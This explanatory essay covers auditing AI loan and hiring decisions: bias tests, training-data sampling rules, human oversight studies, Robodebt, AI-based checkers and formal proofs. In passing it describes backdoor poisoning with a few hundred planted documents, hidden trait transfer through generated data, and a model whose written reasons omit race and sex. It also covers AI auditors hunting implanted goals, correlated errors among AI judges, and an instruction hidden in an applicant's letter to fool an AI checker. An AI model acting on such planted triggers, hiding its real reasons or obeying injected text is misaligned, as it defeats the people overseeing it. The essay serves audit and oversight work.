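A rejected applicant usually wants to know about one decision, and an auditor can't judge that decision from averages. A tool that approves men and women at equal rates may still have rejected a particular woman because of her sex. The natural check is to run her application again as a man's. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) bases an audit of hiring decisions on such comparisons.

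To repeat the decision, the auditor needs the exact application, the model version, the instructions, the lending rules the tool looked up that day, and the settings that control randomness. If the model's developer has retired that version, nobody can repeat the decision, and the log is the only evidence left. The log should also record what the loan officer did with the recommendation. The AI Act requires documentation and logs for high-risk systems, but Verma and colleagues report that many developers regard documentation as slow and optional, and that weak logging already makes audits harder.

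Randomness limits what an auditor can prove, even with a good log. Suppose the tool recommends approval in 50 of 100 runs for the woman's application and in 70 of 100 when the auditor changes only her sex. Her sex clearly affects her chances. But the tool ran only once on the real application, and it approved her in half of the test runs, so the auditor can't say that she lost the loan because she is a woman. A court would have to decide whether a lower chance is itself a harm.

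Many language models will give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons may leave out factors that affected the outcome. Karvonen and Marks checked the reasons given by Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates to interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, changing the candidate's apparent race or sex reversed the decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either. It gave neutral grounds, such as experience, that an employer could have passed on in good faith.

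Written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems that a model can't solve without working through the steps. Screening a CV doesn't require this, and a routine loan application may not either. An auditor should therefore treat the tool's explanation as a claim to test. If the tool's explanation for refusing a loan is low income, the auditor can raise the income in the application and see whether the decision changes.

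### Monitoring instead of one-off audits

Optimists accept most of these limits and conclude that the one-off audit is the wrong tool. Unlike factories or human loan officers, AI systems produce records of everything they do. If companies kept those records in a standard form, checks could run all the time. Facchini proposes that every model response should carry a version record, that deployers should check their models continuously, and that a change of model should trigger a new audit.

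Continuous checks would partly solve the problem of small samples. A bank with 100,000 applicants a year, half of them women, collects the 2,880 needed for the earlier comparison in about eleven days. It could also rerun a fixed set of invented applications every night and detect an unannounced update by morning. A small employer could run the same nightly test, but would still wait years for enough real applications. Regulators could combine small employers' records, but the combined results may hide one employer whose cut-off score is unfair.

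Frequent checks also bring frequent false alarms. A nightly test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm would raise about 18 a year on a tool that never changed. A stricter threshold reduces them but requires more test cases or slows detection. Checks after an update can also give false reassurance. In the simulations in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), auditors who compared a model before and after an update sometimes concluded that a disparity had shrunk when it had not. A standard log is also of little use unless a person or program reads it.

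Data on outcomes would be the best evidence, because they show whether the tool was right. But a bank learns only whether the people it approved repay, not whether the people it refused would have. If the tool wrongly rejects good borrowers from one district, its repayment record will still look excellent. To find such errors, the bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants the tool would refuse and track their repayments. Few banks will volunteer to do this, because if 500 such loans of $5,000 each had a default rate of 20 per cent and the bank recovered nothing from the defaulters, it would lose $500,000 before interest.

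Auditors need the most data to measure rare failures, which by definition seldom occur in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures to expect by multiplying the failure rate by the volume of use, and points out that models with similar test scores can differ tenfold. Monitoring can correct such an estimate within days if the failures are frequent and someone notices them. If the failure is a model helping to build a weapon, the first outcome to learn from would be an attack, so auditors have to rely on tests that try to provoke the behaviour beforehand.

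## What an audit can show about training data

Tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour work only if the auditor thinks of the right provocation. An auditor may therefore hope to find the cause of a fault in the model's training data. For the bank's loan tool, the vendor's extra training data might be 50,000 past loans, few enough for a program to check every record. But the general-purpose model the tool is built on learned from so much text that nobody has read more than a tiny part of it.

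### What auditors look for

Auditors look for several kinds of fault in training data, including faults in its labels. Labels are the answers or categories that people attach to examples for a model to learn from, such as "repaid" or "defaulted" for an old loan.

| Possible fault | How an auditor can look for it | Why it can be hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful origin | Compare licences, contracts and collection records with the data | A page looks the same whether or not its owner forbade copying |
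| Missing consent | Find personal details and ask for the permission that covers them | The supplier may have had no right to share them |
| Poor labels | Have other people label a sample again | Both sets of people may make the same mistake |
| Banned content | Read a sample and run filters over the rest | Filters miss unusual wording |
| Bias | Compare groups across the whole collection | Every single record may be accurate |
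| Tampering | Search for odd patterns and trace their source | A planted document can look ordinary |

Reading documents one at a time is least useful for finding bias, such as the bank's past refusals of people from certain districts. To find it, the auditor has to compare refusal rates between districts and work out who is missing from the data.

Auditors cannot read all of a large model's training data. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. In English that would be roughly 27 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 1,500 hours a year would need 1.2 million years to finish. Programs can scan all of it, but they find only the faults they are designed to detect.

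### China's sampling standard

China has set numerical pass marks for training data. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, first published them in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which developers were to follow when filing a service with the internet regulator. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025)).

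| Check | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items in all; 96% acceptable | At least 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video; 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the total; 98% acceptable | At least 10% of each type; 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | At least 1,000; 90% acceptable | The same |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300; it refuses 95% or more | The same |
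| Questions the model should answer | At least 300; it refuses 5% or fewer | The same |

Content is unacceptable if it contains any of the risks on an official list, which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to gender discrimination and copyright infringement. Developers must also reject any source, such as a website, if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

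The main text of the 2025 standard requires developers to filter all their training data. It sets a 90 per cent pass mark for answers but no overall pass mark for the training data. The rule for inspecting a sample of the data by hand is now in an appendix marked "for reference", and a developer that trains on both text and images now needs to inspect at least 8,000 items. News reports often cite the 2024 version of this rule, which required developers to inspect at least 4,000 items and find 96 per cent of them acceptable.

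Some of the other reference checks allow no failures. Inspectors check 1,000 items of data that the developer collected itself, and each must have a record of when and where the developer got it. They also search 4,000 items for personal information, and the developer needs the person's consent or another legal ground for any they find. A developer that copied millions of web pages full of names would struggle to pass. The Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard finds it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

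Developers do much of the testing themselves. Under the 2024 document, a developer could assess itself or hire an outside agency, and its managers had to sign a self-assessment. Officials try out a chatbot before they accept its filing, but that tells them little about its training data. The developer also compiles the bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing answers. The 2025 standard suggests using risky questions to improve a model and then retesting it, so the final test may contain questions much like those used to improve the model.

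### What passing means

A random sample of 4,000 items is large enough to measure common faults, however big the data set. If 5 per cent of the items were unacceptable, the developer would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. But a data set of ten billion documents with a 4 per cent fault rate can meet the standard and still contain 400 million unacceptable documents. Some of these will be trivial and others dangerous, but the pass mark gives a defamatory remark the same weight as terrorist propaganda.

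Rare faults can escape the sample altogether. If one document in 100,000 has a particular fault, the data set contains 100,000 such documents. The chance that a sample of 4,000 includes none of them is

*(1 − 0.00001)^4,000 ≈ 0.96*

By the 3/n rule, the developer would have to read about 300,000 documents for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. At a minute each, that would take one inspector 5,000 hours, or just over three years, which a large company could easily afford. The sample could therefore be much bigger than 4,000, though no affordable sample would find the rarest faults.

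Software covers far more. Checking a tenth of the data set means checking a billion documents. But only the unacceptable documents that the software detects count against the 98 per cent mark. If it catches half of them and raises no false alarms, a data set in which 4 per cent of documents are unacceptable will appear to have 2 per cent and just pass.

### What the Chinese police found

During 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security had local police inspect AI models and services that were already filed or registered. It published its findings on 6 December. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026), which credits Bloomberg with the first report in English, reports that more than 60 per cent of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. It also reports that more than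 200 services fell short of China's cybersecurity protection scheme. *Китайська поліція виявила проблеми з даними штучного інтелекту у понад 60% перевірених* (Sizov [Сизов], 2026) gives the same figures and links to the bureau's WeChat post. Neither figure appears in the text that Chinese business outlets carried, such as National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026).

The bureau did not disclose how many companies the police inspected, so "more than 60 per cent" could mean 13 companies out of 20 or over 300 out of 500. In July the ministry had reported over 600 inspections of AI services in the first half of the year, and over 30 warnings, correction orders, closures and similar actions, according to Yicai's *公安部：上半年共侦办利用AI工具生成网络谣言案件170余起* (2026). The number of inspections doesn't show how many companies were inspected, because the police may have inspected one company several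 times.

The bureau also didn't explain how the police chose the companies. The figure of 60 per cent is probably too high for the whole industry if they followed up complaints, but it may be too low if they concentrated on big companies with compliance departments. It also combines minor and serious faults, since a missing log and an illegally copied data set could both count as a problem. It can't show whether Chinese companies handle data worse than American or European ones, because no police force has inspected those in this way.

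The findings show that filing had not prevented these problems. The bureau calls filing "an entry procedure, not proof of security". The internet regulator's two lists had 2,200 entries at the end of October. If the 200 services were all on them, at least 9 per cent of listed services fell short on cybersecurity, however many the police inspected. No similar minimum can be calculated for the data problems, because the bureau gave only a percentage.

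A sample of finished data may not show whether a developer supervised the people who labelled it. Faisal reports that a leading model developer, which the bureau didn't name, had left the vetting and training of its outsourced labelling workers entirely to suppliers. The 2025 standard requires developers to have these workers trained and assessed, and to have someone else review their work. An auditor who read 4,000 labelled items might have found nothing wrong, but would have discovered the lack of supervision by asking for the training records.

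The bureau announced no penalties, but it warned companies that if they can't prove they have followed a written policy, inspectors may treat that policy as evidence of poor management. It also found that most companies focused on preventing unacceptable outputs and had little verifiable control over how data moved and who used it. The filing process probably encouraged this, because officials test chatbots' outputs.

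### Public summaries in the EU

The EU requires disclosure but sets no pass mark. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. In it they list the main public data sets and the websites that supplied the most text, normally the top 10 per cent of those scraped. They must also disclose whether they used customers' data or text written by other AI models, and how they dealt with illegal content and with copyright holders who had refused permission. The deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 is August 2027.

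A newspaper that finds its website in the summary can ask for payment or complain. An auditor can use the summary to learn which sources to ask about, but not to check individual documents. The summary doesn't give the share of banned content, and a small website that someone has tampered with will seldom be among the largest sources.

The AI Office can ask for more, as it did in its first requests in August. Developers have to document how they obtained and selected their data, and how they looked for bias and unsuitable sources, but these are still their own descriptions. National authorities can go further and access a high-risk system's data sets. For the loan tool, though, that access would probably cover only the vendor's 50,000 loans, not the trillions of words used to train the general-purpose model.

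European regulators would learn more if developers also had to report test results from random samples, as in China, and a published list of data sources would tell the Chinese public more. Neither change would let an outsider confirm that the developer had described all of its data.

### Small and hidden influences

Sampling works best when a fault is visible in the document that contains it and does little harm in small amounts. Research published since 2025 shows that neither condition always holds. In one set of experiments, a few hundred planted documents were enough to make a model misbehave whenever a chosen phrase appeared, and the number needed hardly grew with the size of the model or its data set. The models were much smaller than today's largest and the misbehaviour was fairly harmless, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to larger models or more harmful behaviour.

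Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents among ten billion, or one in 40 million. A random sample of 4,000 documents would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. For a 95 per cent chance of finding one, inspectors would have to read about 120 million documents, which at a minute each would take one inspector more than 1,300 years. Software that checked a tenth of the data would scan about 25 of the planted documents, but it could fail to recognise them because they need not contain any banned words.

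Other researchers gave models extra training on a few thousand examples of insecure computer code. Some of the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A careful reviewer could have seen that the code was insecure, but would probably not have predicted the harmful answers.

Data written by another AI model is even harder to check. Researchers gave one model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce long lists of numbers. They removed any numbers with suspicious associations and trained a second model on the rest. The second model acquired the same preference, though this happened mainly when both models started from the same base model. An auditor could read every number and find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the auditor would have to test the second model for that preference or know which model had written the data.

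### What provenance records can repair

Provenance records document where each piece of data came from and what the developer did with it. Under the draft of a companion Chinese standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024), each item would carry its web address, the name of the data set and its supplier, or the identity number of the user who provided it. For text written by an AI model, the developer would also record the model's version and the date. China issued the final version of the standard in April 2025.

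These records are most useful after someone discovers a fault. If a model turns out to have a harmful trait, its developer can find every data set that model generated and every later model trained on that data. The developer can also trace data bought from a supplier who had no right to sell it, and the models trained on it. Inspectors can use the records to check consent and licences, which they can't judge from the text alone.

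If a developer deletes a document from its training data, a model already trained on that document keeps what it learned, and records of the data can't undo that. The developer can retrain the model without the document, at great expense, or try to make it "unlearn" the material, which current methods do imperfectly.

A web address shows where a page was but not what it contained. Someone can buy an expired address and put up a different page before a developer copies it. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text, would show whether a document had changed since the developer recorded it, but not whether the document was trustworthy to begin with. Developers still use data collected years ago, and they can't easily reconstruct records they never kept.

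An auditor also can't tell from the records alone whether they are complete, since a developer could leave out an embarrassing source. Comparing the recorded amount of data with the logs of the training run might reveal a large omission, but not 250 missing documents. Repeating the training from the recorded data would be a stronger test, but for a leading model it would cost about as much as the original run.

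Harmful text can affect a system without being in its training data. *守住数据安全底线，推动人工智能有序发展* (Chen Bing and Wang Bingjiao, 2026), which calls for companies to keep and archive records of their data sources, describes a case from a Chinese television programme. A marketing firm made up a smart wristband and published more than ten articles praising it. Within two hours, several leading chatbots that searched the web for answers were recommending it. The loan tool's database of lending rules has a similar weakness, because even a complete record of the training data would not reveal a false rule that someone added to the database yesterday.

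## Whether people, or other AI systems, can check automated decisions at scale

If someone adds a false rule to the loan tool's database, the loan officer may be the last person who can prevent a wrongful refusal. European law relies heavily on people in this position. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use.

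Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these duties into questions for employers, such as whether a recruiter can adjust a ranking outside a few predefined cases.

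The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap, because a bank could have an officer click "approve" on every recommendation and say that a person decided. The EU's highest court narrowed the gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that people generally cannot do the checking the policies ask of them. It also finds that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because agencies and vendors can point to a human reviewer. Green wants agencies, before they use an algorithm, to produce evidence that their form of oversight works.

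People can also oversee decisions more or less closely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets goals and reviews overall results. The loan officer is in the loop. This arrangement works badly for AI agents because an agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, and approving each one could take a person as much work as doing the task. Gardhouse and colleagues find the AI Act's oversight duties poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

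### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can affect people who are rested, skilled and in no hurry. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

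People may also miss what an AI system misses. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers found 71 per cent of certain cancers unaided, but only 39 per cent when they used an AI system that had missed those cancers. Both experiments included far more AI errors than a hospital would normally see, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it is in practice. In a third experiment, physicians given wrong advice did about as badly when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. A second loan officer who sees the first one's decision may therefore add less protection than a bank expects.

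Fatigue reduces attention over a long shift, and false alarms can reduce it further. Sánchez reports that a widely used American system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. About 88 per cent of its alerts were false, so a nurse who ignored an alert would usually have been right. Nurses need fewer false alerts, and teaching them about automation bias would not solve this problem.

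Time pressure is a separate problem, because it limits even an alert reviewer. A loan officer with an eight-hour day can give 32 applications 15 minutes each. If the bank expects 200 a day, the officer has less than two and a half minutes for each. A bank that bought the tool to save labour has a reason to set the higher target. According to a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), Green has said that overseers are often "on a tight schedule".

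Loss of skill develops more slowly, and the evidence for it is mixed. Before their clinics introduced an AI detector, 19 experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they still did without it. Other changes over those months could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such a detector. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed, which is not a statistically significant change. But within the margin of error, the fall could be about five percentage points,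 close to the Polish result. The two studies also measured different things, so neither settles the question. A bank could watch for the same problem by having its officers judge some applications each month without the tool.

### Hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in hiring and lending, two fields where the AI Act relies on it. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well at adding numbers or had repaid money in a game. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done these tasks.

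About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

Without either system, the professionals favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair system no longer favoured women, while those who used the generic one favoured men. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians. The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, despite the warning.

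They did not follow either system closely, though. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. A biased tool can still do harm when its users often reject its advice. Shifting their choices by only five percentage points changes 5,000 decisions in every 100,000. Regulators therefore shouldn't treat frequent overrides as proof that oversight works.

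The experiment gave the professionals little reason to resist bias. Most of them would have earned more money by always following either system, and they saw six facts about each applicant instead of a real file. But real recruiters also have to satisfy their employers. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

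People followed AI advice more readily in a University of Washington experiment. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and their choices mirrored the bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. The difference between the two experiments suggests that reliance on AI varies with the task and the people, so a regulator can't apply a figure from one workplace to another.

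### When review improved decisions

Training alone does not seem to be enough to stop people from following an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations with serious errors in three of the cases, and that group scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

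In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe a second trial, which tested warnings about particular answers. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, again with errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three AI models from different families. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both warnings together, so the lights may not account for the whole gain.

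Explanations can help too, if the reviewer can compare them with the evidence. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which doctors who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 per cent more accurate than doctors without AI, and 7.2 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its answer. A radiologist can check the scan for a shadow that the model describes. A recruiter who reads that a candidate lacks experience can check the CV, but won't learn from the explanation that the candidate's name also affected the score.

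Another method is to make reviewers form their own opinion before they see the machine's. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which steps like this reduced over-reliance, although users liked them less. They also take time, and an employer that rates software by user satisfaction may remove them.

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI sorted the scans by risk. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read most of the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. This group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group, so the reduced reading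 had not simply delayed their discovery.

In this trial, AI directed people's attention, and people still looked at the scans themselves. The task was also narrow, and doctors could later confirm the result. Sánchez reports that in a trial with open-ended diagnosis, 50 doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors with access to GPT-4 evidently did not benefit from much of its good advice. A human check can therefore introduce errors as well as remove them.

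Most of this evidence comes from short exercises. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, which may not resemble the real work of a tired official. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, concludes that human review is itself a control that organisations must test. For the loan tool, the bank could slip files with known errors into an officer's normal work and count how many the officer catches. Airports do something similar when their scanners show security staff images of weapons that are not really there.

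### What happened without the checks: Robodebt

Australia's government removed most human checks from a mass welfare process in 2015. Its scheme, known as Robodebt, applied fixed rules to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, and IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that it was not technically AI. The system compared the earnings people had reported with tax office records. Where the two differed, it could spread a person's recorded income evenly over the period, a method called income averaging.

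Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits in the second half while correctly reporting no income. A year has 26 fortnights, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. The system would then send the student a demand to repay benefits they were entitled to.

Before Robodebt, officials used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement, and compliance officers took part in the process. Under Robodebt, the system applied averaging automatically unless the person supplied other information that the agency accepted. The royal commission that later investigated found that the new aim was "to reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" at the department, in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

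By the end of 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 Robodebt notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. Despite already heavy public criticism, the government kept the scheme going until November 2019 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average (InDaily Queensland, *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink*, 2023).

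The department could have afforded proper checks. Spending half an hour on each of the 20,000 weekly notices would have taken 10,000 hours a week, or about 330 people checking for 30 hours each. If each person cost A$100,000 a year, the annual total would have been A$33 million.

But those people would have helped only if they had the authority to reject averaging. The method as used was neither accurate nor lawful, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. An officer ordered to apply it would have produced the same false debts more slowly. However, one expert who read the averaging rule could have found the fault behind hundreds of thousands of debts. The commission wanted governments to publish such rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making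 review body*.

Australia has since hired thousands more permanent staff for its welfare services. But according to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), a program now calculates support packages for elderly people, and the assessors who enter the data can't override the result. If so, the assessors' involvement is not human oversight in the sense of Article 14.

### AI as the auditor

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Checking a million decisions by hand at 15 minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for 167 people working 1,500 hours each. Supporters of automated auditing want AI to do most of the reading. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could let courts, legislators and the public search and examine large official records at much lower cost.

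Caputo proposes that judges should defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One evaluation of a tool could then support many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. The agency would keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and some updates to a system would require a new legal process.

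An automated audit of the loan tool could work like this:

1. A program sends the tool invented applications every night and compares the results with earlier ones.
2. An AI model reads the log of each real decision and looks for signs of error, such as a refusal that cites a rule the bank doesn't have.
3. The model sends suspicious decisions to human reviewers, with the passages that raised its suspicion.
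4. Reviewers also examine a random sample of the model's verdicts, including decisions it passed, and reach their own view before they see the model's.

Suppose 1,000 of a million decisions are bad, and the AI checker catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. It flags 10,940 decisions, of which 950 are bad and 9,990 are good. At 15 minutes each, people would need 2,735 hours to review them, about 1 per cent of the time needed to check every decision by hand. Two people could do this in a year.

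The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate and on how common bad decisions are:

| Change | Flags | Flags that are right | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,940 | 950 (9%) | 2,735 |
| 0.1% of good decisions wrongly flagged | 1,949 | 950 (49%) | 487 |
| 5% of good decisions wrongly flagged | 50,900 | 950 (2%) | 12,725 |
| 100 bad decisions instead of 1,000 | 10,094 | 95 (1%) | 2,524 |
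| 10,000 bad decisions instead of 1,000 | 19,400 | 9,500 (49%) | 4,850 |

In the original example, about 11 flags in 12 are false, much like the sepsis alerts, so reviewers may stop taking flags seriously. If they confirm 80 per cent of the real errors flagged, they correct 760 bad decisions and leave 240 in place. If they also wrongly accept 5 per cent of the false flags, they overturn about 500 good decisions.

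Random checks in step 4 are a weak test of how much the AI checker misses. It passes 989,060 decisions, of which 50 are bad. A random sample of 2,000 of these would take 500 hours to review and would probably contain none of the 50. By the 3/*n* rule, a sample with no bad decisions rules out only error rates above about 0.15 per cent among the passed decisions, or nearly 1,500 bad decisions. The checker could therefore be catching as few as 39 per cent of bad decisions despite that result.

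Testing the checker with planted errors takes less work than reviewing a random sample. If auditors add 200 invented bad decisions to the logs and the checker flags 190, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 92 and 98 per cent. The test doesn't show how well the checker catches errors that nobody thought to invent, so a random sample is still useful for finding unexpected errors that are fairly common.

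### How well AI checkers work

Developers already use AI to test AI. Anthropic's Petri, a free tool released in October 2025, has one model hold invented conversations with the model under test while another scores the transcripts. In the tool's first published trial, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 leading models. A human team would have needed far longer to write and read that many conversations.

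AI auditors have been less reliable at finding a cause. In July 2025 Anthropic described an AI agent that investigated a model with an implanted hidden goal. The agent found the goal in about 13 per cent of single investigations. When another agent combined the results of many investigations, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since, so these rates are probably out of date, and a regulator should ask for current ones before relying on an AI auditor.

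The doctors' trial with coloured lights is some of the better evidence that AI can help people judge another AI system's answers, because it measured the doctors' decisions. But the researchers deliberately put the errors in ChatGPT's advice. The three models that rated the advice might share a mistake that ChatGPT made on its own, but they had no particular reason to share the planted ones.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a less formal test. Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop, which lost money. The shop did much better in a later attempt at Anthropic's offices, with improved models, better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. When the same system ran a shop at the *Wall Street Journal*, the AI chief executive did not protect it from customers who set out to manipulate it, and the shop lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

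Shared errors are a serious objection to using several models to check one another. If two models each miss 10 per cent of 1,000 bad decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 10 will get past both. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second model will catch none of the 100 that the first missed.

Research from 2025 suggests that real models fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built the models. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

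*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which presents a tool for overseeing AI-written research, warns that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors of the systems they review, but it does not measure how often they do. A regulator can measure this for its own case by collecting errors that people have confirmed and counting how many each of two checkers misses and how many both miss. Pairing a language model with a simple statistical test may work better than pairing it with a second language model.

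A regulator may also depend on the companies it audits. If the best model for reading logs comes from a developer under investigation, that developer could change the model, raise its price or withdraw it during the audit. It would also know better than the regulator what the model tends to miss. A regulator can avoid some of these risks by running a downloaded model on its own computers, where the developer can't change or withdraw it. That model may be weaker, and its training data may contain faults the regulator can't see.

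The logs are another weak point, because the audited system writes part of them. A log can contain text that misleads an AI checker, such as an instruction to mark the file as sound, hidden in a loan applicant's letter. Fixed fields for the score, model version and lending rule are harder to abuse than free text. Human reviewers also need the original records, because a summary by a misled AI checker would repeat its mistake.

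### What a machine-checked proof can establish

Formal proof avoids the problem of trusting one AI system to judge another. Someone states a property of a program in exact mathematical language, and a person or an AI model writes a proof that the program always has that property. A small, well-tested program called a proof checker then verifies every step. If an AI model's proof contains a mistake, the checker rejects it, so nobody has to trust the model.

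Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partner Theorem had used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, because a security property can't be proved while the code violates it.

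One of these libraries is for a type of computer chip called RISC-V. Its proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, including inputs that no one has tested. They don't cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault. People also still have to check that the mathematical statement means what they intended, because a proof can be correct but prove the wrong property.

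Parts of the loan tool would suit this method. Engineers could prove that the software never releases a loan without an officer's approval, that it records every decision before sending it, and that it never passes the applicant's sex to the model. But the model might infer sex from a career break or a first name, so the last proof would not establish that the tool treats men and women equally.

Fairness is hard to prove partly because people disagree about what it means. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women who apply for a loan would repay it. A tool that approves exactly those people has an approval rate 20 percentage points higher for men than for women. To close the gap, the bank must refuse some men who would repay or lend to some women who wouldn't. Engineers can precisely define a rule that approves exactly the applicants who would repay, or one that approves men and women at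 equal rates, but a government can't use a proof to decide which rule to require.

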